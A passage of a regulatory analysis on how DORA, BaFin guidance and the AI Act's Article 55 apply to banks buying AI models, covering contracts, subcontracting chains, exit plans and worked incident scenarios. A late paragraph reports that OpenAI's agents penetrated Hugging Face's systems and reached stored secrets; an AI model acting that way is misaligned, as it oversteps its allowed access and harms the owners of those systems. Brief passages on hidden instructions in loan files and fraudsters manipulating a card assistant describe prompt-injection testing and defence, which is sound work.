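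The most detailed official advice on applying these rules to AI is *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. It is voluntary and expressly sets no supervisory expectations. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) also calls it non-binding, but concludes that institutions must fully include AI in their existing controls. That conclusion is sound, because most of the guidance explains duties that DORA already makes binding.

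### Is access to a model an ICT service?

DORA's rules on suppliers apply to "ICT services". Katten's *European Commission clarifies definition of ICT services under DORA* quotes the definition, which covers digital and data services provided through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A model that a bank's software calls every day through an API easily meets this definition. Paying per request makes no difference if the service is continuously available. The Commission has confirmed that the definition is intentionally broad and that each institution must assess for itself whether a service meets it.

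When a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer provides no ongoing service and so is probably not an ICT third-party service provider to the bank. But BaFin treats the model as a software asset, so the bank must still manage its risks, including hidden malicious code and unmaintained software libraries. If an IT company in the same banking group runs the model for the bank, that company counts as an ICT third-party service provider.

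### When a model supports a critical or important function

DORA's stricter rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the institution's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its failure or poor performance would materially impair the institution's compliance with its licence or with financial services law.

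Suppose a bank cannot release outgoing payments until a model has checked them for fraud and money laundering. An outage would stop those payments, and the bank could breach the law if the model missed suspicious transfers.

The earlier example of a model that summarises loan files is a borderline case. Suppose the bank receives 300 files a day and has 15 loan officers, who each spend seven hours a day on them. With a summary, an officer needs 20 minutes per file, so the team can handle 315 files a day. Without one, each file takes an hour, and the team can handle only 105:

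300 − 105 = 195 files added to the backlog every day

After a week without the model, almost 1,000 applicants would be waiting. If the bank had kept 45 officers, they could read every file themselves, and an outage would hardly matter. The same tool can therefore become more important when a bank reduces its staff.

BaFin distinguishes AI built into critical functions from assistants that people fully supervise and that play no part in decisions. Loan officers formally make the decisions in this example, but if they read only the summary, a debt missing from it could determine the outcome. A supervisor could also take a stricter view, because DORA's test is whether the *function* is critical, and it contains no express exception for tools that are easy to replace. The bank with 15 officers should treat the summariser as supporting a critical function. The bank with 45 could argue otherwise,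 but should record its reasons and reconsider if it cuts staff.

### The assessment before signing

Before signing any contract for an ICT service, an institution must check whether the service supports a critical or important function and whether the supervisory conditions for the contract are met. It must also assess the risks, investigate whether the supplier is suitable, and look for conflicts of interest. For AI, BaFin advises including in the risk assessment any changes the supplier may later make to the model, such as retraining, and the risk that data reaches the supplier without authorisation.

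Data is the main concern with an API, because prompts leave the part of the cloud that the bank controls. BaFin suggests safeguards such as filtering prompts for confidential material, limiting what some employees may upload, and restricting the tool to less sensitive data. A bank cannot easily apply that last restriction to a loan-file summariser, so it depends more on the contract and the supplier's security.

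The assessment must also cover concentration risk, the danger of relying too heavily on one supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 29 requires the institution to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the institution already has other such contracts with the same supplier or a closely connected one. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives.

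A list of direct suppliers may not show this risk. A bank might buy its fraud tool from one company and its loan summariser from another without noticing that both use the same model. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports a similar concern about concentration and subcontracting among institutions that use language models through external APIs. BaFin suggests using models from several suppliers, but acknowledges that such a setup is more work to operate and maintain.

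### What Article 55 contributes

A provider's compliance with Article 55 is useful evidence in this assessment. Under DORA, institutions may contract only with suppliers that meet "appropriate information security standards". For critical or important functions, they must also consider whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards. A provider that has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and can show an independent review of its defences offers stronger evidence than one that supplies only sales material.

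Even if the AI Office is fully satisfied with the provider, the bank still has to check that its own data stays confidential, that the service is reliable and that the bank can leave the provider. The absence of a Commission finding is weaker evidence than the AI Office's satisfaction, since the office may never have examined the provider's security closely.

Evidence that a provider has *breached* Article 55 may be more useful to the bank. DORA requires institutions to ensure that they can terminate an ICT contract if the supplier significantly breaches applicable law or if there is evidence of weaknesses in how it manages technology risk. A serious failure to protect model weights could satisfy both conditions. This gives the bank a regulatory reason to insist on the termination right recommended in the previous section. To use that right, the bank may have to show that the breach was significant,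 but it does not have to prove that a theft of the weights caused it a loss.

### The register and the compulsory clauses

The institution must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, including the one for the meeting-notes tool, and show which of them support critical or important functions. It must report to its supervisor on new arrangements at least once a year, and the supervisor can ask for the full register at any time. The institution must also tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract that supports a critical or important function.

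An AI service can be missing from the register because nobody at the bank knows about it. BaFin warns that ordinary software may call an outside model through an API, sometimes without the user's knowledge. The bank should therefore ask its existing software suppliers whether their products use outside models, and ask again after major updates.

The compulsory contract terms, in the European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), come in two tiers. The table gives the main ones.

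| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A full description, service levels and the rules on subcontracting | Precise performance targets, so that the institution can act quickly if the supplier misses them |
| Location | Where the supplier provides the service and processes data, with advance notice of changes | No addition |
| Security | Availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data | Appropriate security measures and tested contingency plans |
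| Problems | Help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Supervision | Full cooperation with the institution's authorities | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the institution and its supervisor |
| Testing | Conditions for joining the institution's security training | Participation in its threat-led penetration tests |
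| Ending the contract | Termination rights, notice periods and return of data in an accessible format | An adequate transition period during which the service continues |

The published terms of the model developers described in the previous section would not meet the requirements of the second tier. They limit how often and how quickly a customer can carry out an audit, which conflicts with the unrestricted right in Article 30. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on other forms of assurance, so an independent auditor's report can replace some visits. Letting Anthropic end the contract on 30 days' notice is also hard to reconcile with an adequate transition period.

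These clauses are compulsory for the institution, but DORA does not oblige an ordinary supplier to accept them. If the model provider refuses, the institution cannot lawfully use the model for payment screening, though it may still be able to use it for meeting notes under the lighter rules. According to DORA's recitals, institutions often struggle to negotiate such terms, and sometimes to enforce audit rights they already have.

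Article 30 also does not set a minimum for the supplier's liability or clearly require the supplier to report stolen model weights. The supplier must report developments that could affect its ability to provide the service, but a model usually keeps running after someone has copied it. The bank still needs to negotiate voluntary clauses on both points.

### Testing a model that the supplier can change

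The adopted text of DORA, published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires most institutions to test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be employees, but they must be independent. At least every three years, institutions selected by their authorities must also carry out a threat-led penetration test, in which specialists attack live systems using methods that real attackers might use. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, may use only external testers for these tests.

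If the test includes a supplier, the bank must secure the supplier's participation and remains responsible for complying with DORA. For the loan tool, the testers might submit an application with hidden instructions and check whether the summary omits a debt, which they could do without accessing the machines that hold the model's weights. If a test might harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier can hire a tester to run one test for several institutions, with one of them directing the work.

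A yearly test has limited value if the supplier changes the model a month later. BaFin says that unannounced changes are a particular problem with models from outside suppliers, and that general-purpose models are harder to test than software built for one task. One method it describes is to give the model test questions and have a person or another model grade the answers. The bank should repeat such tests after every announced change, and often enough in between to notice unannounced ones.

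### A workable exit from a model

DORA requires the institution to have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. The plan must allow the institution to leave the service without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the quality of service to clients. It must identify alternative solutions and explain how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

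When a bank stops using a model, downloading its own files is only a small part of the job, because much of the work that makes the tool reliable applies only to the model the bank tested.

| What the bank has built | Why it may not transfer | What the bank should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the standing instructions given to the model | Another model may follow the same words differently | Every version, with the reason for each change |
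| A search index of the bank's documents | It may store text as numbers that only the original indexing model can use | The documents themselves, so that the bank can build a new index |
| A fine-tuned model | The provider keeps the weights | The training examples |
| Validation, the evidence that the tool works well enough | It covers only the version the bank tested | The test files, correct answers and pass marks |

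Suppose the bank keeps 500 old loan files with summaries that experienced officers have checked. The current model handles 485 of them correctly. A possible replacement handles 450 correctly with the old prompts and 480 after the bank rewrites the prompts. The remaining difference of five files could easily be chance. The bank should still look at the errors, because a model that misses debts is worse than one that misspells street names, even if both make 20 mistakes.

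The timetable is just as important. If the bank starts looking for a replacement only when it receives 30 days' notice, approval might take 16 weeks, or 112 days, leaving it without a model for 82 days. At 195 files a working day, the backlog would exceed 11,000 files. If the bank has already contracted with a second supplier and regularly runs the 500 files through that supplier's model, it might need only two or three weeks for final checks and the switch.

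BaFin advises agreeing on export formats before signing and regularly storing copies independently of the cloud supplier. The bank should also keep the connection to the model separate from the rest of its software so its engineers can change models without rebuilding the tool. To test the plan in practice, staff could process one day's files with the second model and do another day's work with no model at all.

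Bank staff need to practise working without a model because a transition period does not help in every case. If the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, the bank needs a replacement it can use immediately, or enough trained staff to handle the most urgent applications by hand.

Keeping a second model ready costs money, and DORA does not require it. A bank could reasonably plan to fall back on manual work for a small lending business. For payment screening, where manual checks could not keep up, a plan that begins with finding a new supplier is unlikely to satisfy the requirement.

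### What supervisors asked for in 2026

On 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* to the chief executives of the banks the ECB supervises directly. She warned that new AI models can find software vulnerabilities and write working attacks at unprecedented speed. By 31 October, each bank had to send its supervisory team an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The letter accompanied a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system.

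In the short term, the letter asked banks to fix vulnerabilities faster, monitor their systems better and check that they managed suppliers adequately. Longer-term measures included replacing outdated technology and improving recovery after an attack. Contracts and service levels with suppliers should also allow for rapid fixes. The letter described banks as "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced technology. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also promised to compare the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

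The three European Supervisory Authorities, the ESAs, had announced in July that they would clarify what supervisors expect, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The result was the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026), dated 31 July. It encourages institutions of all kinds to follow three strategies:

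- **Prevention** includes keeping an up-to-date inventory of technology, including AI components and APIs, and fixing vulnerabilities early.
- **Detection** means looking for weaknesses and intruders continuously instead of at fixed intervals.
- **Management** covers recovery plans, backups, resilience tests and the board's own involvement.

The statement describes DORA and the AI Act as a "solid foundation" for dealing with these risks. It mentions that providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, including on cybersecurity, but does not explain how institutions can use a provider's compliance as evidence. It creates no new duties for AI providers, and its annex gives institutions examples to consider, not additional requirements. A supervisor may still ask a bank why it ignored an example that plainly fits its business.

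### Attackers that use AI and dependence on AI suppliers

Both documents ask institutions to review how much risk they accept from "internal use" of advanced models and from "indirect exposure" to them. Neither explains "indirect exposure", which combines risks that need different responses.

A bank faces attackers who use AI even if it has no AI tools. Most of the ECB's letter and the ESAs' examples concern this risk. The bank's main defences are faster patching, strict access controls, segmented networks and reliable backups. Article 55 helps mainly by making it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model.

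A bank that chooses to depend on an AI supplier takes on risk even if nobody attacks it. The supplier might retire the model, change it without notice or go out of business, and faster patching would not help with any of these. The bank needs the assessment, contract terms and exit plan that DORA already requires, but neither document gives much detail on how to apply them to AI models.

Reducing the first risk can increase the second. The ESAs suggest using AI to scan for vulnerabilities and support security teams, which could make a bank's defences depend on an outside model as well. Access is another problem. TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported in July that restrictions kept euro-area banks from using certain versions of advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In its letter, the ECB supports AI defence tools only if the bank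 first assesses their benefits and risks and keeps people in control. The bank should also include such a tool in its register and exit planning, since it may have to defend itself when the tool is unavailable.

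## Cloud platforms and software vendors between the institution and the model

A bank may buy a model directly from its developer, through a cloud platform or inside another company's software. The developer has the Article 55 duty in all three cases, but the bank's contract may be with a company that has no such duty. Each extra company makes it harder for the bank to check how well the model is protected or to learn of a breach.

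### Three routes to the same model

Suppose three banks use the same closed model to summarise loan files. Bank A calls the developer's API. Bank B calls the model through a cloud platform. Bank C buys lending software, and the vendor's program calls the model in the background.

| | Bank A: direct | Bank B: cloud platform | Bank C: vendor's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's contract | With the developer | With the cloud company, usually alongside the developer's licence terms | With the vendor, which has its own contract with the developer or a platform |
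| Machines that hold the weights | The developer's own or rented ones | Usually the platform's | Those of the developer or platform the vendor chose |
| Who patches | The developer | The platform patches the machines and the software that runs the model; the developer supplies new model versions | The vendor patches its product; the developer or platform patches the rest |
| Where the bank's audit right ends, unless the contract extends it | At the developer | At the platform | At the vendor |

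Bank A has the shortest chain, but it may still depend on a cloud company. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes financial firms as depending on a few AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud providers. If the developer rents its machines from a cloud company, Bank A's right to audit the developer does not automatically give it access to the cloud company's data centre.

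Bank B cannot tell from its bill where the model runs. When Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to its Foundry platform in November 2025, Anthropic stated in its documentation that the models ran on its own infrastructure and that Microsoft handled access and billing. A bank that assumed Microsoft held the weights would have examined the wrong company. For each model, Bank B should ask the platform who operates the machines and who can read the prompts.

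Bank C may not know which model it uses. Even if the contract names the developer, the vendor can switch to another developer's model in a software update, so the bank also needs notice of any change.

### How Amazon divides the work

Amazon has published a fairly clear division of security tasks for Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from several developers. The table follows Amazon's user guide as it stood in 2025, and the last column applies the division to Bank B.

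| Task | Who does it | What it means for the loan-file tool |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the buildings, hardware, network and underlying software | Amazon | The bank has no servers to patch |
| Training the model and producing new versions | The developer | Amazon cannot correct a weakness in the developer's training |
| Running the copy of the model | Amazon, in accounts that the developer cannot enter | The developer does not see the loan files |
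| Deciding who at the bank may use the model | The bank | A former employee's forgotten access is the bank's problem |
| Logging prompts and answers | The bank, which has to switch logging on | Without logs, the bank may be unable to tell which files an intruder saw |
| Resisting hidden instructions in documents | The bank, with optional filters from Amazon | The bank must defend against doctored payslips |

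This arrangement protects Bank B's prompts from a breach of the developer's network, because the developer never receives them.

The weights are more exposed because the developer and Amazon each hold a copy, and a thief could steal either one. Bank B would learn nothing about the developer's copy from an audit of Amazon. Article 55 also requires the developer to adequately protect the copy on Amazon's machines, which it cannot access, so it must rely on its contract with Amazon. The bank normally does not see that contract. If the AI Office has doubts about the hosted copy, it has to question the developer rather than Amazon.

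### Subcontracting under DORA

DORA's detailed rules on subcontracting apply to services that support a critical or important function. Under Article 29, the bank must consider before signing whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service or prevent its supervisor from overseeing the bank. Under Article 30, the contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract such a service and on what conditions.

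The Commission added the details in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532. If Bank C's loan tool supports a critical function, its contract with the vendor must provide, among other things, that:

- the vendor remains responsible for what its subcontractors do, and monitors them;
- the subcontractors meet specified security standards and keep the service running;
- the bank and its supervisor have the same rights of access, inspection and audit against a subcontractor as against the vendor;
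- the vendor announces material changes to its subcontracting in advance, and waits until the bank has approved them or let the notice period pass without objecting;
- the bank may end the contract if the vendor goes ahead despite an objection.

By law, the bank's audit right should therefore extend down the service's supply chain, but a vendor can pass on only the rights it has obtained itself. The developers' published terms give limited audit rights only to direct customers. A vendor that accepted those terms cannot honestly promise Bank C an inspection of the developer, so before signing, the bank should ask to see the relevant clauses of the vendor's contract with the developer.

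The ESAs had drafted a further article on monitoring the whole chain, but the Commission rejected it in early 2025 because it went beyond their mandate. That leaves the bank somewhat freer to rely on its direct supplier to monitor the other suppliers in it.

It is less clear how these rules apply to Bank B. If the developer hands over a copy of the model and the platform runs it, the developer looks more like a software licensor than a subcontractor providing a continuing service. An outage at the developer would not stop the platform's copy. But the bank still depends on the developer for new versions and safety fixes, and could lose the model if the developer withdrew it. A cautious bank would record the developer in its own files and exit plan even if it concludes that the developer is not a subcontractor under DORA.

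Long chains also delay warnings. If the developer must tell the platform about a breach within 48 hours, the platform must tell the vendor within another 48 and the vendor must tell the bank within a further 48, the total is:

3 × 48 hours = 144 hours, or six days

Even if all three companies met their deadlines, Bank C could still learn of the breach almost a week late. It can shorten this delay by requiring the vendor's deadline to start when any subcontractor learns of the breach. The vendor would then need faster notice from its own suppliers, which it may not get. An easier improvement is for the developer to send security notices to the bank and the vendor at the same time.

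### How often suppliers cause failures

Published figures for the share of incidents linked to outside suppliers differ widely, mainly because authorities count different things. The share is one third of ICT failures in the regulators' first annual report under DORA, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). The ECB attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks to outside suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the French central bank, told a conference in Paris in December 2026 that the share in France is 60% of reported major incidents. První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026), a Czech news report on the conference, specifies that his figure includes indirect links to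 suppliers. Including those links probably explains much of the difference.

None of these figures covers AI models separately. EconoTimes reports that malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents, and Article 55 does little about incidents with other causes.

### Patching when attackers have AI

The ESRB's board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to its report *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The main reason was the use of AI to find software flaws, which the ECB also warned banks about.

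Software companies have traditionally had time to fix security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and often allows 90 days for a patch. Once a flaw was known, human experts needed days or weeks to turn it into a working attack. The ESRB warns that a frontier model needs minutes or hours.

A patch can help attackers, as the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to see which code was faulty, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Current models can do this in much less than a day.

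Suppose Bank C runs the vendor's lending software on its own servers. The vendor releases a patch at 09:00 on Monday, and the bank needs three days to test it. If attackers have a working exploit by 09:00 on Tuesday, the bank is exposed for two days even though the vendor has already fixed the flaw. Skipping the tests is also dangerous. The ESRB cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which, by one estimate, cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

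A platform that hosts a model can patch its own servers without waiting for each bank, and it does not have to distribute a file that attackers could study. If the flaw is in an open-source component, attackers can still study the corrected code because it is public. However, the bank cannot test the change before it takes effect.

A bank can do little about a software flaw if the vendor has not written a patch. The ESRB lists slow vendors among the constraints on defenders, along with open-source projects that lack the capacity to keep up and old systems that are hard to secure. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports that in December authorities faced calls to act on poor patching by large technology companies and to develop "quick and dirty" answers to the threat.

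Vendors are fairly criticised for slow patching, since one vendor's delay can expose thousands of customers who cannot fix the product themselves. But a universal deadline, such as 24 hours, would produce some bad patches. A better contract clause would set a short deadline for flaws attackers are already exploiting, require a temporary workaround if the patch takes longer, and allow more time for other flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act will help from December 2027, when its duties on handling vulnerabilities apply in full. Article 55 does not help directly, because it sets no patching deadlines for the other software a bank uses.

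### What the ESRB asks for

The ESRB wants a coordinated response because institutions that each protect only themselves cannot remove a weakness they all share.

| Who | What the ESRB wants |
|---|---|
| AI providers | To take part in the joint response |
| Software providers, security firms and open-source maintainers | The same |
| Financial institutions | To review and update their defences, with committed boards and clear responsibilities |
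| Financial authorities | To give cyber risk due priority, protect payment and settlement systems, and consider closer cooperation alongside existing tests |

It also calls for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new frontier models. In its July report, it noted that Anthropic had revoked access to its latest models, citing US export controls. Using a model through a cloud platform or software vendor does not protect an institution from such a decision, because the intermediary cannot supply a model that its developer has had to withdraw.

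The ESRB's requests to companies are vague. It sets no deadline for a patch and does not specify what an AI provider should contribute. Its warning is "of a general nature", and its specific expectations are mainly for institutions and authorities. However, it identifies the interpretation and enforcement of the AI Act as "possible avenues" for addressing some of the risks.

Article 55 is the most obvious of those avenues. The ESRB expects malicious actors eventually to obtain models as capable as those now in restricted use, through theft, leaks, independent development or open access. In one hypothetical scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model, uses it to attack Europe's payment and settlement systems, and then leaks it so that criminals can join in. The ESRB attaches no probability to this scenario, but it shows why a bank has an interest in the security of models it has never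 used, and why a contract with its own supplier cannot fully protect that interest.

### Critical providers and their overseers

DORA deals with shared dependence through the ESAs' direct oversight of critical providers. Under Article 31, the ESAs must consider four criteria before designating a supplier:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and total assets of the institutions it serves;
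- how important those institutions are to the financial system;
- how far institutions rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard the supplier would be to replace.

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502, which the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) lists among DORA's supplementary rules, specifies the criteria in more detail. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a note from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, describes how the ESAs applied these criteria. The ESAs collected institutions' registers of technology contracts, assessed the suppliers together with national authorities, and gave those they considered critical a chance to respond. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no dedicated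 AI developers.

Each critical provider has a lead overseer, one of the three European Supervisory Authorities. DORA gives the overseer power to demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, including data centres. The overseer can then make recommendations on matters such as patching, encryption, contract terms and subcontracting. Under certain conditions, it can recommend that a provider not use a particular subcontractor from outside the EU for critical functions.

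The provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't follow it. If the answer is missing or inadequate, the overseer names the provider publicly. Financial supervisors then tell the affected banks about the risk, and the banks must take it into account. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to suspend the service or end the contract.

The strongest sanction therefore falls first on the bank. It is also hard to use against the most important suppliers, because hundreds of banks cannot quickly replace the same cloud platform. DORA requires supervisors to consider this danger and to give banks enough time to leave the platform.

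### The periodic penalty

The lead overseer can impose a daily penalty on a provider that does not supply required information, submit to an investigation or inspection, or report on its follow-up to recommendations. The provider first gets at least 30 days to comply. The maximum is 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. For a provider with an annual turnover of EUR 20 billion:

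EUR 20 billion ÷ 365 = EUR 54.8 million a day

1% of EUR 54.8 million = EUR 548,000 a day

EUR 548,000 × 182.5 days = about EUR 100 million

This is half a percent of the provider's annual turnover and a sixth of the EUR 600 million maximum under the AI Act. The two penalties also apply to different conduct. DORA's is meant to make a provider cooperate, so a provider that answers every question can reject every recommendation without paying a penalty.

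Oversight is also limited when a provider is based outside the EU. A bank may keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authority does not object. Otherwise, it must rely on the documents it can get and take its inability to inspect into account in its recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

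### Should AI developers be next?

At the Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they announced no designation and gave no timetable. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also says the framework could eventually cover them.

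DORA lets a supplier apply for designation without waiting for the authorities to act, and requires a decision within six months. A developer might apply for commercial reasons, because banks find it easier to approve a supplier that regulators inspect and the developer may hope to face fewer separate questions from each bank.

Designation would add several things that Article 55 lacks:

| | AI Office, under the AI Act | Lead overseer, under DORA |
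|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harm to the public from the model | Reliable and secure services for financial institutions |
| Customers' data and outages | Mostly outside Article 55 | Included |
| Visits to data centres | Not mentioned in Article 92 | Yes, but abroad only with consent |
| Warnings to customers about incidents | Not required by Article 55 | The overseer assesses whether the provider reports material incidents promptly |
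| What banks learn | At most a public summary | The risks behind a recommendation, through their supervisor |
| Power to order changes | Yes, within limits | No, only recommendations |

The strongest argument for designating a provider as critical is that a lead overseer could then send a team to inspect a data centre and compare what it found with the developer's documents, on which the AI Office largely depends. Oversight would also be easier to fund, because critical providers pay fees that cover its cost.

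Opponents of designating model developers can point out that the overseers already cover part of the problem, because they can ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft about the models on their platforms, and Google and Microsoft also develop models. They can also argue that a designated company that only develops models would have to answer to two regulators about the same servers, and that banks might treat designation as a certificate of quality.

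The oversight would also miss some of the most sensitive systems. Inspections cover systems that provide services to financial institutions or contribute to those services. A developer could argue that an isolated research network holding an unreleased model does neither. Yet the theft of that model might do the most harm, and only Article 55 and the Code address that risk, so designation could not replace a capable AI Office.

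On balance, designation makes sense for a developer whose own API supports critical functions at many institutions, because overseeing the cloud platforms does not cover direct use of that API. The case is weaker if banks use the developer's models almost entirely through platforms already under oversight.

The authorities may struggle to tell these cases apart. The criteria include indirect reliance, but the ESRB warns that the registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, and some institutions are exempt from keeping a register. If 40 banks use the same model inside four vendors' products, the registers may show four modest software companies and no common developer. Before deciding on designation, supervisors could ask banks to name the model behind each important AI tool, which would also force banks like Bank C to find out which models they use.

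## Three failures worked through: who had to do what

Suppose a euro-area bank offers an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions and can block or unblock their cards. A software vendor built and runs the assistant, which uses a closed model with systemic risk. A cloud platform hosts the model by agreement with its developer, the AI provider. The AI provider has signed the Code and never receives the customers' messages. The bank's only contract is with the vendor, which it pays EUR 40,000 a month.

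At night, when the phone lines are closed, the assistant is the main way to block a lost card. The bank therefore treats it as supporting a critical or important function, so DORA's stricter rules apply. The assistant is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply.

### Who does each task

In the table, a party that "acts" must do the work, and a party that "checks" must make sure another party does it. The brackets show whether the duty comes from statute or contract.

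| Task | Bank | Software vendor | Cloud platform | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | No duty | No duty | Acts on its own copy (contract) | Acts, and checks the platform's copy (statute: AI Act) |
| Protecting customer data | Acts, and checks the vendor (statute: GDPR, DORA) | Acts, and checks the platform (statute: GDPR; contract) | Acts (statute: GDPR; contract) | No duty, because it receives none |
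| Patching | Acts on its own systems, and checks the vendor (statute: DORA) | Acts on the assistant (contract) | Acts on the servers (statute: NIS2; contract) | Acts on the model (contract; for systemic risks, statute: AI Act) |
| Access control | Acts for its staff, and decides which records the assistant can open (statute: DORA, GDPR) | Acts for its engineers and the assistant's digital keys (statute: GDPR; contract) | Acts for its administrators (statute: NIS2; contract) | Acts for everyone who can reach the weights (statute: AI Act) |
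| Continuity | Acts, and checks the vendor (statute: DORA) | Acts (contract) | Acts (statute: NIS2; contract) | Acts only if it has promised to (contract) |
| Testing | Acts at least once a year (statute: DORA) | Takes part (contract) | Takes part if it has agreed to (contract) | Acts, but tests for systemic risks (statute: AI Act) |
| Incident notice | Tells its supervisor, the data protection authority and affected customers (statute: DORA, GDPR) | Tells the bank (for personal data, statute: GDPR; otherwise contract) | Tells the vendor (statute: GDPR, NIS2; contract) | Tells the AI Office (statute: AI Act), and customers only if it has promised to (contract) |
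| Exit | Keeps a tested plan (statute: DORA) | Helps with the move (statute: Data Act; contract) | Helps the vendor move (statute: Data Act; contract) | No duty unless it has promised help (contract) |

The Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers switch since September 2025. DORA also requires the bank to include many of the vendor's duties in their contract. The bank has no contract with the AI provider, so it has no comparable power over it.

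### A thief copies the weights

An intruder steals the model from the AI provider's own network. The bank's data and the platform's copy of the model are untouched.

| Time | At the AI provider | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 01:00 | An intruder using an employee's account starts copying the weights from a research server | The assistant works normally |
| Monday, 09:00 | Security staff notice the traffic and block the account | No change |
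| Monday, 15:00 | They confirm that the intruder has a full copy | No change |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The AI provider tells the cloud platform, as their contract requires | No change, since the platform has not promised to pass this on |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The AI provider reports the theft to the AI Office, within the Code's five days | No change |
| Next Wednesday, 07:30 | A newspaper publishes the story | The security team asks the vendor whether the assistant uses this model |
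| Next Wednesday, 16:00 | The AI provider answers questions from the platform and the vendor | The vendor confirms that it does, and that no customer data was involved |

The bank hears of the theft almost nine days after the AI provider noticed it, although everyone has met their reporting deadlines.

The AI provider has probably breached Article 55(1)(d), because an intruder with one employee's account should not be able to copy an entire model without hitting a limit on outgoing data. The provider would have a stronger defence if a foreign intelligence service had spent years preparing the theft. The vendor, the platform and the bank have not breached any duty.

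Only the AI provider has to report. The bank has had no incident under DORA, but Article 19 lets it voluntarily notify its supervisor of a "significant cyber threat". Where applicable, the bank must tell customers who could be affected how to protect themselves. A careful bank would at least consider both, because the thief can now practise attacks on the assistant in private.

Suppose the bank spends EUR 60,000 on retesting the assistant and adding a check before it unblocks a card. Three months later, fraudsters still persuade the assistant to unblock 50 stolen cards, then spend EUR 100,000 with them, which the bank refunds to its customers. The bank bears the full EUR 160,000 itself. It cannot claim the money from the vendor, which promised nothing about the weights, and it has little chance of recovering it from the AI provider, with which it has no contract.

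No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of this kind in 2025 or 2026. The nearest parallel is from September 2026, when US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Extracting capabilities is not the same as copying the weights, so the accusation is better evidence of demand for these models than of weak defences. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of weak defences, because OpenAI's agents also penetrated the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, as IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports.

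### An outage, then a regulator's order

At 01:00 on a Wednesday, a power fault stops the cloud platform's servers in the data centre that runs the model, and the assistant stops answering. At 01:20 the bank's night team switches the app to a simple form that blocks cards without using a model.

The form may be the most valuable part of the bank's continuity plan. EU payments law requires banks to give customers a way to report a lost card at all times. If a bank doesn't, it bears the resulting fraud losses unless the customer acted fraudulently.

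Just after 03:00, the outage passes two of DORA's thresholds for a major incident. A service that supports a critical function has been down for more than two hours, and more than a tenth of its users cannot reach it. The bank classifies the incident as major at 03:10, so its first notification is due by 07:10.

The platform restores the model at 07:00, but the bank keeps the form available because outages can recur. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025 in which database errors at Amazon's Virginia data centres eased at 02:40, but connection errors began at 05:30 and lasted into the afternoon.

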